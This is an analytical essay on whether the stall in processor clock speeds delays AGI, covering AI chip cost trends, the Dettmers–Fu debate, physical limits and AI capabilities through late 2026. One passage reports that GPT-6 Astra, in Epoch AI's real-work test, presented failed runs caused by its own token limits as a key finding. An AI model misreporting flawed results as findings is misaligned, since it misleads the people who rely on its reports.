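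Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) says that AI chips' computation per watt, based on peak speed, doubles every two years. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) also gives 40% a year, but with a doubling time of 2.7 years, which would mean only 29% a year. In its own example, Nvidia's B200 of 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020. That is a rise of 32% a year, which is closer to the lower figure.

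GPUs account for only about 40% of the power that AI data centers use, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. If GPUs became twice as efficient and everything else drew the same power, the same work would take only about 20% less electricity.

Electricity still costs little compared with the chips it powers. A current AI chip draws about 1,000 watts, so its share of a data center's power is about 2,500 watts. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, four years of electricity cost about $7,000, while the chip costs around $40,000. Efficiency matters more to a company that can't get a bigger connection to the grid, because efficiency then limits how many chips the company can run.

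### Slow progress per dollar

Computing had been getting ten times cheaper about every four years, but in 2017 the same drop seemed to take about twelve years (Grace 2017). That would lengthen the doubling time for computing per dollar from 1.2 years to 3.6. Grace checked the trend for the research group AI Impacts because forecasts of AI often assume that hardware will keep getting cheaper at the usual rate.

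Grace used the theoretical peak speed of GPUs and scores from the PassMark benchmark, and called the data "a real mess". Over a few years, a threefold error can hide the whole trend. The new figures also made computing look much cheaper than past trends had predicted, so the old and new series probably measured different things.

A later study by Epoch AI used more data and found faster progress. Peak speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years across all GPUs, and every 2.07 years for those used in machine learning. That is slightly slower than the two-year doubling of Moore's law.

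Ordinary processors did much worse. Database Architects, a blog, compared four generations of AMD's Epyc server processors in 2023, using list prices. Its measure of speed was the number of cores times clock speed times work per cycle. The result depends on which models one compares:

- The 32-core model cost $2,100 in 2017 and $2,730 in 2022, and did twice as much work per dollar.
- The best value in the 2022 range was only 19% better than the best value in 2017.
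- The model with the most cores was 12% better than its 2017 counterpart.

Even the most favourable comparison gives a doubling time of more than five years, though adjusting the prices for inflation would make the gains somewhat larger. The number of logic transistors per dollar also stagnated, even though AMD's chips went from the 14-nanometre generation to the 5-nanometre one. This counts against the reply to the clock-speed argument, because cheaper transistors had been one of the main reasons computing got cheaper. But these are retail prices for processors that are little used for AI, and AMD may have charged more as its products improved.

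### AI chips since 2023

The newest figures for AI chips look much better. Epoch AI estimated how much performance the average dollar bought in each quarter from 2023 to 2025, weighting each chip by how much buyers spent on it. Performance per dollar grew 49% a year after inflation (likely range 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still gave the 49% figure in November 2026.

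The estimate uses the peak speed on each chip's specification sheet. It multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score. This removes most, but not all, of the gain from lower precision. The GB300, a version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip, does 4-bit arithmetic more than twice as fast as 8-bit arithmetic, which raises its score.

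Epoch AI's overview of AI chips gives a slower long-run rate, a doubling about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s. The difference seems to be mainly due to timing. Performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell. A three-year window that ends just after such a jump will show fast growth.

By Epoch AI's figures, a dollar spent on GB300s in 2025 bought 3.7 times as much computing as a dollar spent on A100s in early 2023. But the A100 came out in 2020, five years before the GB300, so the gain between the two chips is about 30% a year, or a doubling every 2.7 years. The long-run rate is therefore a safer guide than the 49%.

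### Margins and shortages

The price of a chip includes the maker's profit, so chips can improve without giving buyers more work per dollar. Suppose a chip costs $10,000 to make and sells for $30,000. If its successor is twice as fast and costs the same to make, but sells for $60,000, the work per dollar of manufacturing cost has doubled, while the buyer still gets the same work per dollar.

Something like this happened with the H100. It was about three times as fast as the A100 at the same precision, but in early 2023 it offered only 27% more performance per dollar, which implies a price about two and a half times as high. Some of the increase must have covered higher manufacturing costs, but we can't tell how much from prices alone.

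The H100 then got cheaper without any change in its design. Epoch AI puts its price at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025, a 25% gain in performance per dollar after inflation.

Google and Amazon design their own AI chips and pay a manufacturing partner for them, so they avoid Nvidia's margin. At the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e gave 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as an H100, and Nvidia's GB300 gave 2.3 times as much. The comparison favors Google's chip because an outside customer would pay more for it than Google does. It still suggests that prices could fall if competition cuts Nvidia's margin, but that would be a one-time gain.

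Shortages tend to lower work per dollar. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a fast, expensive type made almost entirely by three companies. HBM was perhaps the tightest limit on chip production in late 2025, according to Epoch AI's overview. An executive at Micron, one of the three companies, called the gap between supply and demand the worst in 25 years. In 2026 Epoch AI expected a shortage of computing capacity to raise the price of access to the best models.

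Purchase prices also leave out servers, networks and buildings, which add substantially to the cost of chips, according to Epoch AI. Companies that rent computing pay for these too, and they pay more when capacity is scarce, so rental prices can rise even while the hardware improves.

### Fewer bits per number

A standard 32-bit number has one bit for its sign, 8 for its scale and 23 for its digits, which is enough for about seven decimal digits. A common 16-bit format for AI keeps the 8 bits for scale but has only 7 for digits, enough for two or three decimal digits. The 4-bit format on Blackwell chips can represent only eight sizes, each with a plus or minus sign:

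0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6

This works because small groups of numbers share a scale factor. For example, a group might contain the weights 0.31, −0.12 and 0.04. To make the largest weight 6, the scale factor must be 0.31/6, or about 0.052. Dividing each weight by it gives 6, −2.3 and 0.8, which round to 6, −2 and 1. Multiplying the rounded numbers by the scale factor gives 0.31, −0.10 and 0.05. The largest weight is unchanged and the other two are slightly off, but a neural network adds thousands of products at a time, so many of the errors cancel.

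Shorter numbers need less memory, less time to move and smaller circuits to multiply. As a rough rule, halving the bits doubles a chip's speed, so the three halvings from 32 bits to 4 make it about eight times as fast. Two more halvings would leave a single bit, so at most another fourfold gain remains, and networks would probably lose too much accuracy long before that. According to Epoch AI's overview, most of the easy gains were gone by 2025.

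Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit peak speed and purchase prices, and notes that AI training usually runs faster at lower precision. A comparison of three Nvidia chips shows how much of the progress in AI chips depends on the precision used. The prices are in 2025 dollars and follow Epoch AI's figures, with the H100 at its 2025 price.

| | P100 (2016) | H100 (2022) | GB300 (2025) |
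|---|---|---|---|
| Price | about $7,700 | $26,000 | about $42,000 |
| 32-bit FLOP/s | 9.3 trillion | 67 trillion | 80 trillion |
| 32-bit operations per dollar, relative to the P100 | 1 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Operations × bits per dollar, relative to the P100 | 1 | 16 | 37 |
| Lowest precision | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
| Operations per dollar at that precision, relative to the P100 | 1 | 32 | about 150 |

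Over nine years, the work a dollar buys rose by a factor of 1.6, 37 or 150, depending on the measure. The GB300 does less 32-bit arithmetic per dollar than the H100.

The lowest figure understates how much chips improved because Nvidia chose to use new transistors for tensor cores instead of 32-bit cores. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) describes the conflict behind such choices, between AI developers who want speed and scientific users who need high precision. The highest figure fairly measures what AI developers gained, but it is a poor guide to future gains because it includes a one-time fourfold gain from using shorter numbers.

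Speed at a fixed precision is a better guide. According to Epoch AI, AI chips became 36% faster each year at 16-bit operations, doubling in speed every 2.3 years. Tensor cores and shorter number formats added further gains. But the price of a chip also rose, so speed per dollar grew more slowly than speed per chip.

### Dettmers's case that GPUs have stopped improving

The strongest recent argument against continued hardware progress is Tim Dettmers's *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, published in December 2025. Dettmers specializes in low-precision arithmetic, and his work on 4-bit models influenced the design of Blackwell. He starts from the principle that "computation is physical". A useful computation has to bring information from distant places to one spot and combine it there. Smaller transistors have made combining information very efficient, but they have done much less to improve moving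 it.

Dettmers gives the cache as an example. Processors have small caches close to their computing circuits and larger ones further away. All use the same technology, but the larger ones are slower because signals have to travel further. Memory now takes up most of a chip's area. Dettmers says designers could easily build a chip that does 10 million trillion operations a second, but no memory could supply it with data fast enough, so most of that speed would be useless.

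From this he concludes that GPUs "maxed out in performance per cost around 2018". Later improvements, in his view, came from features that designers could add only once:

- 16-bit numbers
- tensor cores
- high-bandwidth memory
- a circuit that copies blocks of data without occupying the cores
- 8-bit numbers
- 4-bit numbers

He thinks his own research has identified the best short formats, so any further change would trade speed against memory. Better ways of connecting chips in racks and data centers would still help, but he expected those gains to run out in 2026 or 2027.

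In the last part of the argument, Dettmers holds that steady progress in AI needs exponentially growing resources. Suppose each equal gain in ability takes ten times as much computing as the one before. If the price of computing also falls to a tenth between gains, each gain costs the same. If the price stops falling, the second gain costs ten times as much as the first, and the third a hundred times as much. He therefore gave scaling "maybe one, maybe two more years".

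Dettmers is right that moving data is the harder problem. An H100 generating text for one user spends almost all its time waiting for memory. He is also right that several of the big gains can't be repeated, and the 32-bit row of the table fits his view of price-performance fairly well.

But half of the features he lists as having kept progress going after 2018 were already on sale by then. Nvidia's P100 had 16-bit arithmetic and high-bandwidth memory in 2016, and tensor cores arrived in 2017. If designers have kept finding one-off improvements since at least 2016, a list of past ones isn't enough to show that they have found the last. His claim that AGI won't happen also depends on his definition, which requires AGI to do physical work.

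### Fu's reply

Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level GPU software at the AI cloud company Together AI, replied a week later. According to Together AI's *Yes, AGI Can Happen* (2025), he accepted that the physical constraints are real but argued that AI is nowhere near them. Training runs such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 often reached only about 20% of their chips' peak speed, and companies running trained models often reach less than 10%. Fu thought better software, chips designed alongside that software, and training in 4-bit numbers could bring the next tenfold gain.

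He also called current models a lagging indicator, because developers had trained them on older chips. The results of training on clusters of 100,000 or more of the latest GPUs were not yet known. Epoch AI's data support his point about the delay. For leading chips since 2017, the median time from a chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years.

The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* brought the two together in January 2026. Their positions are closer than their essays' titles suggest. Low utilization results partly from the problem Dettmers describes, because circuits do no work while they wait for data. Software can reduce the wait by moving less data or by moving it while the circuits do other work, but it can't shorten the wires.

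Most of the gains Fu describes are also one-off. Raising utilization from 20% to 50% would give a factor of 2.5, and going from 8-bit to 4-bit training would give at most another factor of 2. Together that is fivefold, and a new generation of chips with twice the speed would make it tenfold. But utilization can't exceed 100%, so improvements of this kind must end. A tenfold gain equals almost six years of progress at 49% a year, but it covers less than a year and a half of growth in the computing used to train frontier models, which has risen fivefold a year since 2020.

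### The chips and models of 2026

By late 2026, the evidence was mostly against Dettmers's claim that GPUs "will no longer improve meaningfully". Blackwell's gain in performance per dollar was large even on a measure that mostly ignores lower precision. Hardware has also recently improved the most in data movement, which his essay names as the obstacle. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold in a year, while its capacity to run AI agents, measured by an index that also counts memory and the links between chips, grew 4.6-fold. Both figures cover the same growing stock of chips, so data movement improved relative to computing by a factor of almost 1.8.

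The use of short numbers has gone as Dettmers expected. According to SemiAnalysis, DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese model from 2026, has a mixture of 4-bit and 8-bit weights. Models like this already get most of the saving from 4-bit weights.

Dettmers's forecast about scaling has another year to run, but there was nothing like a plateau in its first year. In November 2026, Epoch AI's dashboard showed that the best models had gained 14 points a year on its capabilities index since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without step-by-step reasoning. However, training costs had been growing 3.5-fold a year while the computing used grew fivefold. Computing per dollar therefore rose only about 43% a year, and most of the growth in computing came from spending more money. Dettmers is right that this can't go on indefinitely, although better hardware was still offsetting part of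 the cost.

### How far away the physical limit is

In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer worked out that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

minimum energy = kT ln 2

Here T is the temperature in kelvins and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. At room temperature, the minimum is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules.

An H100 at its peak 16-bit speed uses about 7 × 10^−13 joules per operation, enough to erase 250 million bits at Landauer's limit. But an operation involves hundreds of logic gates, and a gate with two inputs and one output loses about one bit per use. If an operation erases 250 bits, the H100 uses about a million times the minimum energy, though this ratio depends on the number of bits assumed.

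A factor of a million is about 20 doublings, which would take 41 to 54 years at the rates Epoch AI gives for AI chips. Koomey and colleagues cite a similar calculation by the physicist Richard Feynman, who estimated in 1985 that computers could become 100 billion times more efficient. By 2009 their efficiency had risen by a factor of about 40,000, which left a factor of 2.5 million.

Real chips will run into trouble long before they reach Landauer's limit. A switch working at the limit would be useless, because the random motion of heat would flip it about half the time. The chance of an error falls exponentially as the energy rises, but a chip as fast as the H100 has so many switches working at once that it would need about 70 times the minimum energy per switch to run for a day without an error.

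Wires are a bigger obstacle. Charging one millimetre of wire on a chip to 0.7 volts takes about 10^−13 joules, some 35 million times Landauer's limit for the single bit it carries. All the energy an H100 uses for one operation would charge only about 7 millimetres of wire. Shrinking the transistors hardly changes the energy needed per millimetre. Dettmers's point about moving data therefore applies to energy as well as speed.

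Engineers can shorten the wires by stacking memory on top of the processor, but this makes heat harder to remove. They can also lower the voltage. Halving it to 0.35 volts would cut the energy to a quarter, but the threshold voltage would also have to fall, and leakage would rise steeply, as it did when clock speeds stalled.

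## What AI achieved while clock speeds stood still

We can now test the claim that stalled clock speeds put AGI far off against more than two decades of AI progress since 2002. The results we should expect depend on how strong the claim is. If AGI is impossible without faster clocks, AI should have stopped improving before it reached the abilities that seem to need the most intelligence. If the stall merely delays AGI, AI should have fallen behind the forecasts people made while clock speeds were still doubling. And if the stall only holds back work whose steps must be done one after another, AI should have advanced quickly on work that can be split into parts and done in parallel, and slowly elsewhere.

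### Four systems and their chips

In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the main annual contest for recognizing objects in photographs. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of the images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton's *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that training took five to six days on two GTX 580s, gaming cards that had launched at $499 each. The card's arithmetic cores ran at 1,544 MHz and its core clock was 772 MHz, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GeForce GTX 580 1536 MB Review*. Even the higher speed was about half that of the fastest Pentium 4 of 2002.

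One image takes about 1.4 billion FLOP to pass forward through AlexNet, and training roughly triples that. The network went through 1.2 million images about 90 times, so the total was

(4.3 × 10^9) × (1.2 × 10^6) × 90 ≈ 5 × 10^17 FLOP

The two cards together had about 260 times the peak speed of the Pentium 4, which at the same efficiency would have needed almost four years. Suppose instead that clock speeds had kept doubling every two years. By late 2012 a Pentium 4 would have run at about 98 GHz and finished in about 44 days, still eight times as long as the GPUs took. For this job, parallel hardware more than made up for the lost growth in clock speed. (GPUs would presumably have had faster clocks in that world too, so the stall may still have cost AI something.)

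Better methods also helped. AlexNet used a simpler kind of artificial neuron. In a test, a smaller network with these neurons reached the same error six times faster than one with the traditional kind. Krizhevsky and colleagues write that they could not have experimented with such large networks without the simpler neurons. They expected to improve their results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available".

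The board game Go is a good test of the claim that the stall delayed AI, because we have a forecast about Go from before the stall. In 1997, when clock speeds were still climbing steeply, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat people at Go. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 19 years later, in March 2016. During the match it ran on Google's first AI chips, which had 65,536 multipliers and a clock speed of 700 MHz, less than a quarter of the Pentium 4's.

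DeepMind had trained an earlier version of AlphaGo, which beat the European champion in 2015, on 50 GPUs for about four weeks. If each GPU could do 5 trillion FLOP/s, typical of a fast GPU at the time, training took at most 6 × 10^20 FLOP.

GPT-3, the language model OpenAI announced in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that comes to

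6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3 × 10^23 FLOP

OpenAI used Nvidia's V100 GPUs, which run at up to 1.53 GHz. Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. xAI's cluster had about 200,000 GPUs, mostly H100s.

| | Training hardware | Clock speed | Training computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 2 GTX 580s | 1.54 GHz | 5 × 10^17 FLOP |
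| AlphaGo (2015 version) | 50 GPUs | about 1 GHz | at most 6 × 10^20 FLOP |
| GPT-3 (2020) | V100s | up to 1.53 GHz | 3 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Grok 4 (2025) | about 200,000 GPUs | up to 1.98 GHz | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |

All of these chips had lower clock speeds than the desktop processor of 2002. From AlexNet to Grok 4, training computation rose about a billionfold. If Grok 4 used the whole cluster, a factor of 100,000 came from using more chips. Each chip also did about 490 times as many operations per cycle, partly because the H100 works with numbers stored in fewer bits. Longer training and better use of the chips account for a factor of about 17, and faster clocks for a factor of 1.3.

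### What AI could do by late 2026

AI's progress has been most surprising in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

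Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters, but expected AI to reach only 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. The best models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd says he was wrong because he assumed the faster progress since 2024 might not last, and because he misread benchmark scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

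Other abilities have improved quickly too. In spring 2025, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) reports that by summer 2026 the gap was 0.26 points, too small to be statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals still did better than every individual AI system. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart 2026) reports that within six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy video game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90% of their runs at its basic difficulty.

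So AI can advance a great deal without faster clocks. The last step to AGI might still require them, but nothing in the record supports that claim. Its defenders would have to explain why the remaining abilities need faster clocks when the ones AI has already gained did not.

The stall may or may not have delayed AI. AlexNet might have come sooner with 98 GHz processors, but nobody can test that. Still, anyone who pushed their forecasts back after 2002 because of clock speeds would have moved them in the wrong direction for Go and mathematics.

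The narrow claim about chains of steps has held up better, but these chains have been less of an obstacle than the claim might suggest. The evaluation group METR measures the length of the longest tasks that models complete at least 80% of the time, based on how long a skilled person takes to do them. Most forecasters expected this length to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did in April. A three-hour programming task contains many steps that depend on earlier ones.

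Models are also completing such tasks faster. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its new model of 2026, OpenAI estimated that Astra took about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, while its predecessor took about 75. Astra scored higher too, at 72.6% against 65.7%. Clock speeds did not come close to doubling between the two models. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, describes Astra as "lightly looped", which presumably means that it sends each token through some of its layers more than once. If so, OpenAI found extra sequential steps useful, which fits the narrow claim, but it added them by changing the model's design.

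### Real work is harder

Despite these results, AI models did badly when Epoch AI tried giving them its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. The six included the two models ranked highest on Epoch AI's own index of AI capabilities.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), an account of the previous round a month earlier, gives a clearer idea of what went wrong. Hong, Burnham and Bye graded the models on work such as designing graphics and planning research, using the same criteria as for a human employee. The two best models met 65% of the criteria on average. They may have met the easier criteria and missed the hard ones, so they weren't necessarily 65% of the way to doing the job. A manager would have rejected or revised every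 piece of work.

In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but allowed them too few tokens. As a result, 22% of the runs ended without an answer, and GPT-6 Astra presented these failures as a key finding about the models. In another task, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch AI's graphics and still produced a cluttered chart.

A faster processor would not have prevented either mistake. Both models finished their work without detecting what was wrong with it, so more speed would only have produced the same errors, including the cluttered chart, in less time.

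However, Epoch AI had dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If testers remove the tasks that models can do, the models will keep failing all the tasks that remain. The test also uses a specialist standard. Most people would fail these tasks too, so the test is better evidence against AGI if AGI must match experts than if it must match a typical person.

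Whether AGI has arrived now depends partly on how it is defined. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said at Astra's launch that it had, according to Latent Space. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer, and concludes that Claude Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. Mollick, an entrepreneurship professor, told the model to launch a business that would need no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas, chose a newsletter for equipment sellers about upcoming park and water projects, and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues. He would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of MBA students at the end of a semester.

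But Mollick stopped before the business opened, so nobody knows whether the model could have run it. His definition also leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many. The broader definition of AGI is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, and the evidence of late 2026 suggests that it has not arrived. Nobody knows how near it is, because the missing judgment might come with the next few models or might need a new idea.

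### Doubts that don't depend on hardware

Many sceptics think artificial general intelligence needs several new ideas. They think AI has to generalize better, keep learning after training, learn from less data, plan at several levels of detail and become more reliable, and that more computing power alone won't produce these improvements. Their case would be just as strong if processors ran at 12,000 GHz, so it doesn't depend on the stall in clock speeds.

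Generalization means handling things unlike the training data. DeepMind's MuZero, for example, learned 57 Atari games but could not have played a 58th without more training. In spring 2025 sceptics could also point to ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that people can solve fairly easily. GPT-4o scored zero, and the best model mentioned at the time got about 4%. In 2026 OpenAI reported that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a later, interactive test in the same series.

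Sceptics had said beforehand that no score on such a test would prove that a system was an AGI, so they haven't simply changed their standard after seeing the results. The mathematics results are harder for them to explain, because a model can't have memorized a solution that nobody had found. At least in mathematics, then, AI now goes well beyond its training data.

A sceptic can reply that this is unusually easy in mathematics, because a computer can check proofs. A developer can therefore train a model on any number of problems and check every attempt. There is no similar check for whether a chart or a research plan is good. The tests at Epoch AI fit this reply, since Hong and colleagues found that models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that involves judgment or picking up a pattern from examples. Performance also varies within technical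 work. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record for mathematics on Epoch AI's index but scored below Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

The lack of continual learning is a stronger objection. A model's parameters normally stop changing when its training ends. An employee whose chart is corrected will usually make a better one next month, but a model starts its next job with the same parameters. Rereading old instructions and notes helps, and a model can respond to criticism within a conversation. Mollick asked Fable to recreate a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the second was a children's game about ringing bells. Fable fixed each problem within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out. No result from 2026 shows a model steadily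 improving at a job over months, as a new employee does.

These achievements also don't show that AI learns from less data. DeepMind's AlphaStar began learning the video game StarCraft II from 971,000 games between people, which would take 18.5 years to play without a break at ten minutes each. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, hundreds of times more language than a person hears in a lifetime. A model that has solved an open problem in mathematics may still have needed far more examples than any mathematician. Needing so much data matters more for jobs that leave few written records than for subjects with plenty of text.

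Planning at several levels means breaking a large task into smaller ones, and those into smaller ones again. Making a sandwich, for example, includes fetching the bread, which includes walking to the kitchen. Longer METR tasks and Mollick's business plan suggest that models can now do a fair amount of this planning on a computer, though Astra still scored only 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0.

Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's creators, was more worried about reliability. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he did not expect language models to disappoint economically, but thought that if they did, the reason would be that "you still have to look over the answers and double-check everything". Small error rates add up in long tasks. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it completes a task of 100 steps with probability

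0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

At 99.9% per step, the chance rises to about 90%. A model that can find and correct its own mistakes does much better than this, so Astra's failure to recognize its own faulty experiment matters.

Mollick thinks the remaining weaknesses are no longer mainly simple errors or invented facts, so reliability has clearly improved since 2023. But a person still had to check all the work at Epoch AI, and Todd agrees with most forecasters that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined sales to reach a rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the rate passed $100 billion by July. A sceptic would care more about how much extra profit the customers made, which sales figures don't measure.

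## What computing trends can say about when AGI arrives

The clock-speed argument uses a hardware trend to predict when AGI will arrive, and so do some of the people who reply to it. But nobody can turn a trend into a date without also knowing how much computation AGI needs:

years until AGI = log(computation needed ÷ computation available now) ÷ log(yearly growth)

Hardware trends only help with the growth rate, and they account for only part of that.

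### Spending, prices and algorithms

AI developers can get more from computing in three ways. They can spend more, they can get more operations for each dollar, or they can find methods that need fewer operations for the same result. Forecasters multiply the three together and call the product effective computation:

effective computation = dollars × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

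If a new method can train an equally good model with half the operations, algorithmic efficiency has doubled.

Operations per dollar on AI chips have lately grown about 1.4-fold a year, but spending by the leading developers has grown much faster. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year.

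The whole industry is growing more slowly. By January 2026, the world's AI chips had the computing power of more than 15 million H100s, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. This rate covers newly sold chips, not all chips in use, and reflects both spending and price-performance. Dividing it by the 1.4-fold annual gain in price-performance leaves spending growth of about 1.8-fold a year.

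Algorithmic efficiency is the hardest of the three to measure. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of ability. They then assumed that

ability = k × ln(training computation) + b

where b rises when methods improve. To find k, they compared Llama models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods, and got an average of 0.168. Among the best models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a given ability therefore fell each year by a factor of

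e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

This estimate is very uncertain. The factor is 4 with k from the Llama 2 models alone, and 20 with k from Llama 3.1. The full range is from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50.

The method also assumes that better algorithms help small and large training runs equally. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical counterexample in which dividing a model into experts makes training only 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP but 4 times as efficient at 10^25. Part of the gain from such an algorithm depends on having enough hardware to use it.

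Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, also writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in models' capabilities in recent years. His evidence includes the size of Anthropic's training runs. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, under a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4 a year earlier. The forecaster Vladimir Nesov noted in a LessWrong discussion, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), that the largest Claude models could have used more. But Anthropic says that some of the models below that level were the best of their time.

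### An illustrative calculation

Suppose AGI needs a thousand times as much effective computation as developers use today. That number is invented, so the result isn't a forecast, but it helps to show how much each source of growth matters. With 2.5-fold growth in chips and sixfold growth in algorithmic efficiency, effective computation grows

2.5 × 6 = 15-fold a year

and a thousandfold gain takes about 2.6 years.

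| What keeps growing | Growth per year | Years to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Spending, price-performance and algorithms | 15-fold | 2.6 |
| Spending and algorithms | 10.7-fold | 2.9 |
| Algorithms only | 6-fold | 3.9 |
| Spending and price-performance | 2.5-fold | 7.5 |
| Price-performance only | 1.4-fold | 20.5 |
| Clock speed only | 1.034-fold | 207 |

If chips stopped getting cheaper per operation, the wait for AGI would be about four months longer. If cheaper chips were the only thing still improving, the wait would be about 20 years. How much a hardware stall matters therefore depends on whether spending keeps growing and algorithms keep improving.

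The largest uncertainty is also about algorithms. If the sixfold estimate is replaced with either end of Ho and colleagues' range, the wait becomes as short as 1.4 years or as long as 7.5. The choice of hardware trend matters less. Replacing the 2.5-fold yearly growth with the fivefold growth that Epoch AI gives for the largest training runs shortens the wait from 2.6 years to 2.0.

### Algorithms need experiments

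The calculation treats algorithms as independent of hardware, but researchers need computation to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × experiment computation^0.45

By this formula, ten times as much labour with the same chips makes progress only 3.5 times as fast. If chips stopped getting cheaper, researchers could run fewer experiments than they otherwise would, and algorithms would improve more slowly. The 2.9 years in the table is therefore somewhat too short.

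AI can now do some of that labour. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast over the past year as over the year before. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with research, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would also have bought its faster researchers more chips for experiments, and that counting those chips reduces AI's share to less than half.

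Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on that assessment, thinks AI's effect is much larger than a doubling suggests. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that labour is only one input to better algorithms, and that algorithms are only one input to better models. AI would therefore have to speed up researchers perhaps tenfold to double the overall pace. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

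The blogger nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic's acceleration might be a one-time gain from introducing models that reason at length before they answer. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast when it introduced such models in 2024, a year before Anthropic's acceleration. AI couldn't yet help much with research, so it can't have caused OpenAI's acceleration. Outsiders can't rule out that Anthropic's was the same kind of gain, because most of the evidence is redacted.

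The pace of progress can change abruptly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) examined how well 13 OpenAI models predicted text from OpenAI's own code. On a logarithmic scale, the error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A forecast that extended the earlier trend would have been wrong within months. Better methods and more computation can both reduce the error, and the curve doesn't show how much each contributed.

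### Forecasts from the brain

Forecasters have often used the brain to estimate how much computation AGI needs. Moravec estimated 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 operations per second, and expected $1,000 to buy that much in the 2020s. Kurzweil estimated 10^16 and expected $1,000 to buy that by about 2020. He expected machines to match human intelligence by 2029, because he thought the software would take longer than the hardware.

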